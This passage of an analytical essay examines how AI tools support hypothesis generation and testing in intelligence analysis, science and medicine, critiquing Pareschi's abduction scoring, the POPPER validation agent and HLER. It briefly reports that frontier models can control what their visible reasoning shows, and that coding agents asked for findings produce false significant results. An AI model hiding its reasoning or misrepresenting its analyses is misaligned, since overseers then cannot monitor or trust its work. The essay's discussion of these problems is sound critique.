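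Ellis also said that the AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts". This is hard to reconcile with drafting key judgments, which are the main conclusions of an intelligence report. Whoever drafts one uses induction to choose an explanation and decide how confidently to word it. Even if an analyst must approve the draft, she starts from the model's conclusion, which makes anchoring more likely. It would probably be safer for her to write the judgment first and ask the model to find fault with it. Checking a finished draft against tradecraft standards already works roughly this way.

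Lakshmi Raman, the CIA's chief AI officer, divides the work by importance. In GovCIO Media's *CIA’s Future Relies on Human-AI Collaboration, CAIO Says*, she leaves critical decisions, risk assessments and determinations of intent to people, and uses AI to process data faster. But sorting data determines which evidence an analyst sees and can weigh. If the model gives a low rank to a report containing the one fact that would have suggested another explanation, the analyst makes a critical decision without that fact.

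The CIA's leaders want to adopt AI quickly. SC Media's *CIA reorganizes to embrace AI and quantum computing* (2026) describes a restructuring of the agency's technology and acquisition offices, partly to make buying commercial technology easier. DiMolfetta's *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (2026) reports that the director, John Ratcliffe, said the agency could not wait for a risk-free approach because, as he rightly noted, none exists. But the rules for using AI output are unsettled. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It* lists open questions, including how analysts should source and validate AI-assisted work and how much confidence to attach to it.

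### The debate in the CIA's journal

*Studies in Intelligence*, the CIA's professional journal, has published much of the argument. The contents list in CIA's *Studies in Intelligence Vol. 69, No. 3 (Extracts, September 2025)* (2025) includes Leon Niemoczynski's case for abductive reasoning in analysis. In the following issue, *Spycraft and Intelligence in the AI Era* (2025) proposed replacing the traditional intelligence cycle with a system in which collection, analysis and dissemination happen at the same time. That would be faster, but would make it harder to meet Peirce's condition that the inquirer choose what to test beforehand. An analyst whose evidence arrives while she is still forming the hypothesis would need to write down her predictions and when she made them, so that anyone could tell whether they came before the evidence.

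In *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), Deborah Pfaff of the National Intelligence University warns that language models generate many "convincing-but-wrong hypotheses" and that analysts may give the output too much weight because it sounds authoritative. A long list of hypotheses should be less likely to omit the true one, but each false hypothesis takes time to refute, and good prose makes the false ones harder to spot.

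*AI and Expertise*, by William Martin (the pen name of a counterintelligence analyst), starts from the idea that intelligence is itself delegation. A policymaker can't attend another government's meetings or watch its missile sites, so she delegates both the sensing and the sense-making to an intelligence service. On this view, an analyst who hands part of the sense-making to a language model is passing on work that was entrusted to her. The policymaker may not know that she is relying partly on a model. This seems a good reason to tell her which parts the model did, even where the analyst checked them.

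In *Judgment Under Tempo*, Justin Edmondson, a senior analyst at the Office of Naval Intelligence, argues that platforms which reward speed and easily readable output gradually make deep understanding and restraint harder to sustain. He says nobody intends this and it rarely shows up as an immediate error. If he is right, an agency can't count on its error reports to reveal the problem. This also makes his claim hard to test, although an agency could at least count how many hypotheses its analysts consider, and how often they withhold a conclusion, before and after it introduces a new platform. He proposes making analysts choose their analytic posture explicitly.

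William Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, sees changing too slowly as the greater danger in *Software-Defined Intelligence*. He proposes six forms of what he calls software-defined intelligence, with investments and policy changes to bring them about, and warns that the intelligence community could otherwise become obsolete before it realises it. He and Edmondson could both be right. Customers may well go elsewhere if the agencies are slow, and the agencies may still lose some judgment by speeding up.

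One possible compromise is to use AI tools to keep better records. As The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* points out, the alternative hypotheses an analyst considered usually don't accompany her finished report. The tools could record them as she works, in a log that others can search and audit. This would help a later reader reopen a rejected explanation, but it would not make the analyst consider more explanations.

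### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Long before language models, analysts had a method to avoid settling on one explanation too early. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, set out the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). The analyst lists the plausible hypotheses, preferably with colleagues, and then the evidence. She draws a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, and judges row by row how consistent each item is with each hypothesis. An item that fits them all equally well doesn't help her choose. She then provisionally favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, even if another has more evidence for it. She checks whether her conclusion depends on one or two items, reports the rejected hypotheses along with the favoured one, and says what future events would change her mind.

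Suppose an intruder gets into a ministry's network and does nothing for ninety days. Spies might wait because they are patient, and criminals might wait to avoid detection, so this row of the table is nearly useless for telling them apart, even though the delay is striking. An offer to sell the ministry's passwords would be much more informative, because it fits crime well and espionage badly.

Experiments with ACH have been discouraging, although the method is sensible in principle. Lehner, Adelman, Cheikes and colleagues (2008), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, found that it reduced confirmation bias only among participants with no professional experience of analysis. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, compared analysts who had just learned ACH with others from the same cohort who used no set method. The ACH group was better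 at judging which information was useful, but the other group's probabilities were slightly more accurate. The researchers reduced the mean error by 61 percent by adjusting each analyst's probabilities so that they added up correctly and then averaging them across analysts. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) examined how fifty analysts worked and found that those trained in ACH did not follow all of its steps.

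These experiments used artificial tasks and fairly brief training, so ACH could still be useful in an investigation that lasts months. But they give little reason to expect better conclusions just because a language model fills in the table faster. They do suggest having software do the adding and averaging, which doesn't require a language model.

### Pareschi's proposal

*Analytic Abduction* (Pareschi, 2026) presents its method as a way to add to ACH a measure of how causes interact and a rule for when to commit to an explanation, both of which ACH leaves to the analyst's unaided judgment. Remo Pareschi, a computer scientist at the University of Molise in Italy, wants to prevent what he calls premature convergence. This happens when people, language models and other AI components work on a problem together, and the first to reach a confident conclusion tends to settle it for everyone. His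 system can instead return several explanations, with the reasons for not yet choosing one and the evidence that would distinguish between them. He calls this "suspended decomposition", but this section uses the plainer term "suspended commitment".

First, people and detection software describe what happened by listing the observations, recording how they are connected and giving each a weight. In Pareschi's invented cyber case, an intruder enters through a supplier's software update, lies dormant for about ninety days and harvests credentials. The intruder then moves through the network with ordinary administrative tools, gathers data in the victim's cloud storage and copies it out during routine backups.

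In the abduction step, a language model receives this description and a library of possible causes, such as "supply-chain compromise" or "time-delayed activation", which people have compiled with a model's help. The model combines the causes into candidate explanations, and an analyst can add others. For the invented case, it proposes a patient state intelligence operation, a sophisticated criminal operation, and a state posing as criminals.

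Experts then rate how each pair of causes within an explanation interacts. The rating, κ (kappa), runs from −1 to 1. A positive value means that the two causes reinforce each other, a negative value that they weaken each other, and zero that they are independent. A program calculates how closely the text describing each cause matches the texts describing the observations, and combines these matches with κ:

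score = fit × (1 + η × coherence) / (1 + η)

Fit is the weighted average of the matches, and coherence is a weighted average of the κ values. The parameter η, which Pareschi sets at 0.3, controls how much coherence matters.

Finally, the institution sets a threshold, τ (tau), according to how serious a wrong decision would be. An explanation is ready for commitment only if its score reaches τ and exceeds the score of every plausible, incompatible rival by a margin. The margin grows with τ and is about 0.10 when τ is 0.75. A person still decides whether to act on an explanation that passes both tests, since there may be diplomatic or operational reasons not to.

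In Pareschi's case all three explanations pass the threshold. Crime scores 0.832, the state operation 0.812 and the state posing as criminals 0.799. The margin requirement blocks commitment because crime's lead of 0.020 is far too small to act on. Pareschi remarks that a system that simply took the highest score would have chosen crime "wrongly", but he invented the case and nothing in it establishes who was responsible.

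Experts also have to say which explanations are incompatible, and this case is a good reason to keep them in that role. Based on shared causes, the program rated the state operation and crime as compatible, at +0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1. The experts rated them −0.6 because the two call for different countermeasures. Without that correction, the margin between the two would not have applied. However, the rule uses only the sign of this rating, so choosing between −0.2 and −0.7 has no effect on whether the system commits.

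### A small attribution case

A smaller case shows what happens when no explanation reaches the threshold. Suppose investigators at the ministry know only that the intruder came in through a software update, waited ninety days and copied staff passwords. The model proposes two explanations, each with two equally weighted causes. The espionage explanation combines patient access, which matches the observations at 0.90, with intelligence collection, at 0.70. The crime explanation combines password theft, at 0.90, with resale of access, at 0.66. Experts give the espionage pair a κ of 0.6 and the crime pair 0.4. Each explanation has only one pair of causes, so its coherence equals κ. The ministry sets the threshold, τ, at 0.75.

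| Stage | Explanation | Fit | κ | Score | Reaches 0.75? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First findings | Espionage | 0.80 | 0.6 | 0.73 | No |
| | Crime | 0.78 | 0.4 | 0.67 | No |
| Six weeks later | Espionage | 0.90 | 0.6 | 0.82 | Yes |
| | Crime | 0.65 | 0.4 | 0.56 | No |

At first the output consists of both explanations, a note that they are incompatible and that neither passes, and a description of what to look for. If criminals are responsible, someone should try to sell the access or demand a ransom. If spies are, they should keep returning to read documents without trying to make money. Meanwhile, the ministry can reset its passwords and isolate the supplier's software, because both steps make sense under either explanation, but it should hold off on accusing a foreign government.

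Six weeks later, the intruder is still reading files on trade negotiations, and no offer of sale has appeared. Suppose this raises the match for intelligence collection to 0.90 and lowers the match for resale to 0.40. Espionage now passes the threshold and leads by 0.26, well over the margin. The ministry may commit to that explanation, but officials still have to decide what to do.

The longer output is useful because it includes what to do next. An analyst who received just "espionage, 73 percent" could only accept or reject it. Officials in Pareschi's public-health example also know what to do next. Three explanations of an outbreak remain open, but they can introduce sick leave at once because it would help under all three.

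However, the formula only turns matches and κ values into scores. Someone still has to work out what each explanation predicts, and so what evidence to look for. Pareschi assigns this work to people and AI together without specifying a procedure, so the deduction that makes the output useful is the least developed part of the proposal. The deduction also depends on auxiliary assumptions, such as how soon criminals sell stolen access. If they might keep it for a year, six quiet weeks would be little evidence of who the intruders were.

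### Similar words and supporting evidence

The small case assumed that the match for resale would fall when nobody offered the passwords for sale, but with Pareschi's method it might rise. The program represents each text as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and gives a high match to texts with similar embeddings. In the run he reported, he averaged the embeddings of the words, which discards their order. "Nobody has offered the access for sale" and "resale of access" could match well because they are about the same thing, even though the first is evidence against the second.

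Pareschi acknowledges that language-embedding programs handle negation poorly, and his own outbreak example shows how much this can matter. One of the five observations is that schools transmitted the disease only weakly, even though they were open. Of the eight possible causes, school transmission matched this observation best, at 0.79. Its overall match with the outbreak was 0.96, close to the 0.98 for workplace transmission, which the observations directly support. Hospital transmission scored 0.97, although none of the observations mentions a hospital.

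Much of this comes from how the program combines matches. It increases a cause's match with one observation if the cause also matches connected observations, which pushes most totals towards 1. A simple average gives much lower figures, between 0.27 and 0.58, but school transmission still ranks third of the eight causes.

The language model did not propose schools as part of an explanation, so the mistake never reached the final output. If it had combined schools with workplaces and households, and the experts had given that combination κ values like the others, the explanation would have scored about 0.83, higher than the commuting explanation at 0.78. The scoring would not have caught the error. In effect, whoever selected the candidates had already weighed the evidence about schools.

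Pareschi replies that poor matches should make the system suspend judgment more often, which does little harm. They do have this effect in both his examples, but the errors may not fall evenly on all the explanations. If similar wording happens to favour one explanation, that explanation can pass both the threshold and the margin. A better embedding program would reduce the problem but not remove it, because two texts can be about the same subject without one supporting the other. Bayes' rule instead uses the probability of the observation if the explanation were true.

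### What κ and τ can be trusted to do

κ has a different weakness. In the ministry's case, suppose an expert rates the two parts of the espionage explanation at 0.9 instead of 0.6. The investigators have found nothing new, but the score rises from 0.73 to 0.78. Espionage now passes the threshold and leads crime by 0.11, which is just enough for commitment. Causes that reinforce each other make a better story, and a better story isn't necessarily a truer one.

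The formula also penalises explanations whose causes act independently. Pareschi says that it leaves the fit unchanged when every κ is zero, but his equation divides it by 1.3. Such an explanation would need a nearly perfect fit of 0.975 to reach a threshold of 0.75. This looks like a correctable slip, but as it stands, the system is biased towards causes that work together, even though an intrusion may result from two unrelated failures.

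In his own examples, the cyber case and the outbreak, the explanations rank in the same order on fit alone as on the final score. The rankings therefore came from text similarity, the weaker part of the method, and the experts' work on κ did not change them.

The case for τ is better, because technical staff shouldn't decide how much risk a government accepts, and a visible threshold lets others ask why it is set where it is. But to choose a threshold sensibly, officials need to know how often explanations with a score of 0.75 turn out to be true. The scores are not probabilities, so 0.75 doesn't imply three times in four, and Pareschi says that he has not validated the calibration in any domain. A new embedding program could also change every score, making the same τ stricter or laxer.

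An agency could test this by running the system on old intrusions whose perpetrators later became known. It would need to fix τ before looking at the results, and compare the system's choices with those of analysts who had the same evidence. The test would also show how often the true explanation was among the candidates, which may matter more than how well the system ranked them.

### Causes outside the library

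The system can propose only explanations built from the causes in its library. Eight causes allow 255 combinations, but none includes a ninth cause. Suppose a ministry employee copied the passwords and made it look like an outside attack. If the library covers only outside attackers, the model can't build this explanation from it, and more evidence about spies and criminals won't add the missing cause. Pareschi acknowledges that his method assumes the library contains the causes at work. He also says that a suspended result shows only that none of the supplied explanations stood out, and that the true one may not be among them.

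This makes low scores hard to interpret. When both explanations stay below τ, the evidence may be thin or the true cause may be missing, and the output looks the same either way. If the evidence is thin, the analyst should collect the evidence on the list. If the true cause is missing, she should go back to abduction, because the list covers only evidence about false explanations. Pareschi leaves recognising a missing cause to future work. For now, one simple precaution would be to ask a second model, and a person who has not seen the candidates, to propose explanations without using the library.

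An opponent can also exploit the rule. Pareschi describes attackers who imitate another group, strengthen a false explanation until the defender commits to it, or keep the evidence ambiguous so the defender never commits. A high threshold helps against a weak imitation but makes it easier to keep the defender undecided. The rule has no time limit, so somebody has to decide when waiting has become more dangerous than committing to a wrong explanation.

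The calculation leaves a good record because an auditor can recompute a score from its inputs. A model's written reasoning is a weaker audit trail because frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked, as the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). This advantage applies only to the scoring. The auditor can see which explanations the model proposed but can't reconstruct why it left others out.

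She could also see whether a manager had demanded a culprit before any explanation passed the threshold. Pareschi accepts that his system can't prevent this, only make the decision traceable. Traceability could be the system's most practical benefit in an agency under the pressure Edmondson describes, provided someone outside the chain of command reads the record.

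## AI agents that derive and run tests of a hypothesis a person supplies

Pareschi did not specify how to work out what evidence each explanation predicts. POPPER, a system named after the philosopher Karl Popper, uses language models for that step. A person supplies one hypothesis, such as "Gene ZAP70 regulates the production of Interleukin-2" (IL-2, a protein that immune cells use as a signal). Agents then derive predictions from it, test them on existing data and combine the results into a verdict. The system therefore does the deduction and the induction. The abduction is done beforehand by the person, or by a model that gave them the hypothesis.

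Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) built POPPER, presented in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, because language models now produce hypotheses faster than people can check them. They also proved a limit on how often POPPER will accept a false hypothesis. The proof is sound, but it assumes that the agents derive and run each test correctly.

### How POPPER tests a hypothesis

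Popper held that evidence can refute a hypothesis but never prove it. The POPPER system tries to refute the null hypothesis, which is the opposite of the person's hypothesis. In this case, the null hypothesis is that ZAP70 does not regulate IL-2. If the tests refute it, the system accepts the person's hypothesis. Popper wanted scientists to try to refute the hypothesis they favoured, so the system follows him only loosely.

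A design agent starts each round by proposing a narrower null hypothesis that data can test, for instance that ZAP70's activity does not correlate with the activity of IL-2-related genes across tissues. This agent receives the names and columns of the available tables and the results of earlier tests, but not the data. It criticises and revises its proposal, and a relevance checker, also a language model, rejects proposals that are not relevant enough to the main hypothesis. An execution agent then writes and runs the code for the test. The program combines the result with the earlier ones and either accepts the hypothesis or starts another test, up to a fixed maximum.

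In the ZAP70 run, the agents first looked for physical interactions between the ZAP70 protein and proteins in the IL-2 pathway, and found no evidence. They then ran the correlation test, which favoured the hypothesis. Another test produced no result. The last test linked rare variants of the ZAP70 gene to immune traits, and the system accepted the hypothesis.

### P-values, e-values and when to stop

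A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. A type I error is rejecting a null hypothesis that is true, which in POPPER's case means accepting a false claim. When the null is true, an analyst who plans a single test and rejects the null only if the p-value is 0.05 or less will make this error at most 5 percent of the time.

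An analyst who keeps testing until something works loses her protection against false positives. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) points out that five independent tests at the 5 percent level have about a 23 percent chance of producing at least one false positive. POPPER decides after every test whether to run another, so it needs a measure of evidence that stays valid under this kind of repeated testing.

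POPPER uses e-values. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) defines an e-value as a statistic that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. An e-value is like the payoff from a bet. A gambler starts with one dollar, bets against the null, and may stake all her winnings on the next bet or stop whenever she likes. If the null is true, the odds give her no advantage, and her chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20, whatever she does. POPPER therefore multiplies the e-values from successive tests and rejects the null when the product reaches 1 divided by the chosen error rate. That threshold is 20 for a 5 percent error rate and 10 for a 10 percent rate.

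The execution agent produces p-values, which the program converts:

e = k·p^(k−1), where 0 < k < 1

Vovk and Wang explain why this works in *E-values* (2019). The area under the formula's curve between p = 0 and p = 1 is 1. When the null is true, an exact p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, so the e-value averages 1. If k is 0.5, the e-value is 0.5 divided by the square root of p.

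| Test | p-value | e-value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.04 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Second | 0.01 | 5 | 12.5 |
| Third, if it favours the claim | 0.0625 | 2 | 25 |
| Third, if it does not | 0.64 | 0.625 | 7.8 |

A product of 25 exceeds the required 20, even though a p-value of 0.0625 alone would miss the usual 0.05 threshold. If that p-value were 0.64, the product would be about 7.8 and POPPER would not accept the claim, although a further test could still raise the product.

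Being free to stop at any time requires stronger evidence. A single test would need a p-value of 0.000625 to reach 20 by itself, compared with 0.05 for an analyst who planned only that test. Someone also has to fix k beforehand. If k were 0.1, the three p-values that gave 25 would give only about 14, so an analyst who chose k after seeing them could decide whether the result reached 20.

The ZAP70 table in Huang and colleagues' paper contains an error. Its p-values of 1, 0.0088 and 0.00047 convert to e-values whose product is about 61, but the table lists 30.78. Both figures exceed the paper's threshold of 10.

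### Error rates, power and the comparison with scientists

Huang and colleagues tested POPPER at a 10 percent error rate, mostly with the language model Claude Sonnet 3.5. One set of hypotheses, DiscoveryBench, contains 86 from published research in six fields. The others are about which genes regulate the immune proteins IL-2 or interferon-gamma, and the correct answers come from a gene-editing experiment. The researchers created false hypotheses by shuffling columns of the data to remove real relationships. Power is the share of true hypotheses that a method accepts.

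| Method | False claims accepted: DiscoveryBench / IL-2 / interferon-gamma | True claims accepted, in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3% / 8.2% / 8.5% | 63.8% / 58.0% / 59.1% |
| POPPER without its relevance checker | 13.4% / 34.0% / 30.0% | 61.0% / 89.7% / 71.7% |
| POPPER with Fisher's method in place of e-values | 31.1% / 26.4% / 17.3% | 74.1% / 80.0% / 65.0% |
| A general-purpose coding agent (ReAct) | 7.8% / 0% / 0% | 38.3% / 1.0% / 2.0% |

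POPPER's rate of accepting false claims stayed close to 10 percent on all three sets. Fisher's method, another way to combine p-values, assumes that the tests are independent and that the decision to stop testing doesn't depend on the results. It accepted more true claims than POPPER did, but also far too many false ones. The general-purpose agent accepted few false gene hypotheses, mainly because it accepted almost no hypotheses at all.

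POPPER still missed about four in ten true hypotheses. The model that writes its summary is instructed to return "False", rather than "undecided", whenever the tests fail to reject the null. A biologist who reads "False" may drop a good idea that the system only lacked the data to support. "Not shown" would be more accurate, and the fix would take one line of the prompt.

Nine computational biologists and bioinformaticians each checked two IL-2 hypotheses using the same data as POPPER. POPPER's error rate and power were similar to theirs, and it worked 9.7 times faster while running 2.5 times as many statistical tests. The speed difference is convincing, but the study is weak evidence that POPPER is about as accurate as the experts. It had only nine true and nine false hypotheses, so one extra mistake would change the error rate or power by 11 percentage points.

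The results also depended heavily on the language model. POPPER accepted 78 percent of the false IL-2 hypotheses with Claude Haiku 3.5, but only 3 percent with OpenAI's o1. With o1, however, it also accepted only 34 percent of the true ones. Developers have since released much stronger models, which may well do better. But the formula and the threshold were the same in every run, so they can't keep the error rate down by themselves.

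### What the null hypothesis has to imply

The proof assumes that if the main null hypothesis is true, every narrower null that the agents test is also true. For example, if ZAP70 does not regulate IL-2, its activity must not correlate with that of IL-2-related genes. This is doubtful because T cells, a type of immune cell, use ZAP70 and also make IL-2, so tissues with many T cells could show high activity of both even if neither affected the other. The derivation needs the auxiliary assumption that nothing else makes the two vary together. If that is false, the test will detect a real correlation that POPPER will wrongly count as evidence of regulation, and more data would only make the p-value smaller.

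A language model judges whether the implication holds. The design agent is instructed to check this rigorously, but the relevance checker is instructed to score how relevant the test is, from 0.1 to 1.0, based on the strength of the evidence, the link to a mechanism and the predictive value. A test can be highly relevant without following from the null, as with the correlation test. The checker helps, since error rates on the gene hypotheses rose to 30 percent or more without it, but it screens out irrelevant tests better than confounded ones.

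Three of the researchers rated 90 proposed tests with the same scoring guide as the checker. They rated 77 percent strongly relevant and the checker rated 84 percent so, which made the checker slightly too lenient. A language model also categorized 128 failed runs, and people spot-checked its work. Of these runs, 17 percent involved a test that did not follow from the main hypothesis, and 36 percent involved a misinterpreted p-value. In one false positive, the design agent proposed testing whether genetic variants near the gene RAB39A affect immune traits related to IL-2. The execution agent instead looked up whether variants affect RAB39A's own activity in one type of white blood cell. It found a strong effect and converted it into a tiny p-value, although the effect was not evidence about IL-2.

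The shuffled data could reveal only some of these errors. Shuffling a column of scores leaves the high scores in it, so a mistake like the one about RAB39A can still show up. But shuffling breaks the link that T cells create between ZAP70 and IL-2, and so removes the confounding that makes real data misleading. The measured error rates of 8 to 10 percent probably understate how often POPPER would accept false claims about real genes. A better test would leave the data intact and use genes that the gene-editing experiment found to have no effect on IL-2.

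Multiplying e-values also assumes that each p-value remains valid given the data that earlier tests used. If two rounds ran nearly the same test on the same table, and each returned a p-value of 0.0025, the product of their e-values would be 100, although either result alone gives only 10. POPPER's rule can therefore count the same evidence twice, whereas Cogent's maximum rule ignores a second piece of evidence even when it is independent. POPPER's design agent has instructions to avoid redundant tests, but this again relies on a model's judgment.

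### Choosing and running the statistical test

Keeping the data from the design agent is a sensible precaution because it stops the agent from basing a test on a result it has already seen. The execution agent, however, inspects the data, chooses a statistical test to suit them, and sometimes refines its approach after seeing the output. Strictly, this breaks another condition of the proof, that the agents fix the test before they look at the data. Huang and colleagues saw no sign of deliberate manipulation in the failed runs, but an honest agent can also bias a result by revising only the analyses that look wrong to it.

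An agent's choice of methods can determine whether its analysis supports the hypothesis. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) gave two agents the same American health survey. They told one to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no connection. Both agents used defensible methods, and they obtained p-values of 0.0006 and 0.855 respectively. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran nearly 5,000 analyses of three datasets. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between agents told it was implausible and agents encouraged to search for support. Telling agents only that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made a modest difference.

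Some agents respond differently. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) reports that two coding agents barely changed their estimates when told to pick whichever defensible result best matched the hypothesis, though one of them mostly changed its verdict instead. POPPER's prompts call for rigour rather than a particular answer, so the bias from this source is probably much smaller than in Fa and Culjak's demonstration. POPPER's verdict also comes from a fixed threshold, which is an advantage over letting a model decide what its estimates mean.

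Agents also choose unsuitable tests without any pressure to do so. *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) assembled 425 problems from economics, biology and medicine, each with a question, a dataset and an expert-checked answer. On the harder half, GPT-5.4 reached the right conclusion in 58 percent of attempts, but it also reported a p-value close to the reference in only 31 percent. In one problem it identified a few extreme values in data on tumours, ran a method that such values distort, and reported an association that a more suitable test did not find. Stronger models have come out since, and Miao and colleagues considerably improved a much smaller model by training it on simulated problems. But when an agent does choose an unsuitable test, an e-value calculated from the resulting p-value is unreliable too.

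Fa and Culjak object more broadly that POPPER only reanalyses existing data. Its design allows for laboratory experiments, but so far its "experiments" have been statistical tests on fixed tables. If T cells explain the correlation between ZAP70 and IL-2, twenty more correlation tests may all mislead in the same way, whereas switching off ZAP70 in living cells could show whether it affects IL-2.

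### When there are many hypotheses

Even if every assumption holds, POPPER limits the share of false hypotheses that it accepts, which is different from the share of accepted hypotheses that are false. Suppose a language model generates 1,000 hypotheses and 100 are true. At roughly its measured rates, POPPER would accept 60 of the true ones and 90 of the 900 false ones, so 60 percent of the accepted hypotheses would be false. If half of the 1,000 were true, that share would fall to about 14 percent.

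Huang and colleagues warn about this and suggest two remedies, both of which they left for later work. The first is to divide the tolerated error rate by the number of hypotheses, which for 1,000 hypotheses would raise the threshold from 10 to 10,000. The second, which is less strict, is to control the false discovery rate, the average share of discoveries that are false.

*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) describes DISCO, an agent system that looks for patterns in how a language model behaves. DISCO fixes the statistical test the first time it examines a hypothesis, before it generates any data, and hides the studied model's outputs from the agent that picks hypotheses. POPPER uses existing tables, so it can't fix a test before the data exist, but its execution agent could write its test plan from the column names before opening a table.

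### HLER proposes hypotheses from the data

In *HLER* (Human-in-the-Loop Economic Research), Zhu and Wang (2026) have agents do the abduction as well. HLER starts from a dataset and a broad topic. Agents list the variables, compute summary statistics and correlations, and propose research questions. After a person picks one, agents run the analysis, then write, criticise and revise a paper. The person then decides whether the result is credible and interesting enough to finalise.

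The question-writing agent produces more feasible questions when it can see a profile of the data. In 14 runs on three datasets, 87 percent of its questions were feasible, meaning that the variables existed and the available methods could address the question. The figure was 41 percent when the same model knew only the dataset's name and the general topic. Twelve of the runs produced a complete paper, for about a dollar each. An AI reviewer's scores for the papers rose from 4.8 to 6.3 out of 10 over the revisions, but Zhu and Wang acknowledge that the reviewer and the writer used the same language model.

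A question can be feasible to test and still be poorly posed. In the main example, HLER used the China Health and Nutrition Survey, with 285 variables and 57,203 observations, and proposed eight questions. The researcher chose the question of whether more education reduces "the occupational gender gap among rural women". A gap between men and women is hard to measure among women alone, and the main analysis related education to type of occupation. A person at the first gate could have caught this, but only by reading the question critically rather than just choosing the best of the eight.

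### Proposing and testing on the same data

The profile that makes HLER's questions feasible also creates a statistical problem. Suppose an agent looks at 20 variables that have nothing to do with income. If the variables are independent, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will correlate with income at a p-value of 0.05 or less. If the agent then proposes that variable as a cause of income and tests the idea on the same data, the test will succeed because it repeats the observation that suggested the hypothesis. On new data, it would succeed only 5 percent of the time. Peirce's rule about choosing the proposition beforehand guards against this mistake.

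HLER keeps a log of every question it generates, including the rejected ones, along with the results of earlier analyses. A reader can then see that a published result was one of eight candidates and demand a stricter p-value threshold, such as 0.05 divided by 8. Zhu and Wang say that the system "does not solve the multiple-testing problem" and leave the correction to the researcher. The log also counts only the questions that the agent wrote down. An agent that reads a table of correlations before writing eight questions has in effect considered far more than eight. The 285 variables in the Chinese survey form 40,470 pairs, and if none were truly related, about 2,000 would still have a p-value below 0.05.

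The gates may also add to the problem. If the person approves papers partly because they are interesting, she will tend to approve those with striking results, some of which are flukes.

Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave four frontier agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported a significant result 54 to 98 percent of the time, whereas a valid test would do so 5 percent of the time. Some agents tried to correct for the number of analyses they had run, but the corrections were insufficient because the data had also influenced which analyses they ran. Lindon, who works at Netflix, argues that agents reproduce familiar errors just by optimising for an answer, even without any intention to mislead.

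Gunsilius and colleagues propose a correction that uses something no human analyst offers: a researcher can reset an agent and run it again. She reruns it on many random subsamples of the data and counts how often it chooses the same analysis. Let a be the share of reruns that choose it when its p-value on the subsample is at least as low as the reported p, and b the share when it is higher. Then:

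corrected p = p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b)

Suppose the agent reported p = 0.02, and it chooses the same analysis in 80 percent of the favourable subsamples but only 30 percent of the others. The corrected value is 0.052, just above the usual threshold. If the two rates are equal, whether the data were favourable did not affect the choice, and p stays at 0.02. In simulations, the correction brought false positives down to nearly 5 percent. The correction assumes that the agent describes its analysis accurately, that it behaves on small samples much as it does on the full data, and that it picks the same analysis often enough for the two rates to be estimated. The last condition may not hold when the request is "find me something interesting".

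The method also requires that nobody changes the instructions after seeing the data or the results. This makes it hard to apply to HLER, where a person picks the question from a list that the data helped to produce. A researcher can rerun the agents from that point on, but she can't repeat her own choice 200 times without remembering her earlier choices. Her choice adds judgment to the process, but the method can't measure the bias that comes from it.

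Splitting the data works whether a person or an agent chooses the question. HLER could profile half of the households in the Chinese survey, propose questions from them and let the researcher choose one. It would open the other half only after she had fixed the analysis. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* describes a stricter version for machine-learning experiments, in which the program makes the reserved file physically inaccessible to the agent's code, so the separation doesn't depend on the agent following instructions. Splitting the survey would leave only half the data for the final test, which would therefore miss more real effects. HLER's reviewing agent would also have to request its extra analyses before anyone opened the reserved half, because any later revision would be a response to data that should have stayed unseen until the test.

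## Doctors and AI in diagnosis, and who names the first hypothesis

A researcher can set aside half of a survey's responses for the final test. A doctor has no such reserve with a single patient, but she can order a new test after she names a hypothesis, which meets Peirce's condition of choosing beforehand what to test. Researchers have also run randomized trials of how doctors and AI divide the work of diagnosis, showing some doctors an AI system's opinion before they had formed their own and others only afterwards.

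### Differential diagnosis

Doctors call their set of hypotheses a differential diagnosis. DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) retells a case from Microsoft's research on AI diagnosis, in which a patient had been falling repeatedly for months. The patient also had weak legs and bleeding gums, bruised easily and was losing teeth.

The doctor first uses abduction to list possible causes. A nerve disease would explain the falls and the weakness, a clotting disorder would explain the bruises and the bleeding, and scurvy (a severe lack of vitamin C) could explain all of them. She then uses deduction to work out what she should find in each case. A nerve disease should show up in nerve tests, and a clotting disorder in a clotting test. Scurvy should come with low vitamin C in the blood and some reason for it, such as a poor diet. Induction was easy in this case because the patient had had gastric bypass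 surgery and rarely ate fruit, and a blood test confirmed scurvy.

A normal vitamin C result would have counted against scurvy only on the assumption that the patient had not just started taking vitamins. But in a case like this, having scurvy on the list of possible diagnoses matters more than weighing the evidence for it, because laboratories don't routinely measure vitamin C and a doctor who hasn't thought of scurvy is unlikely to come across the evidence.

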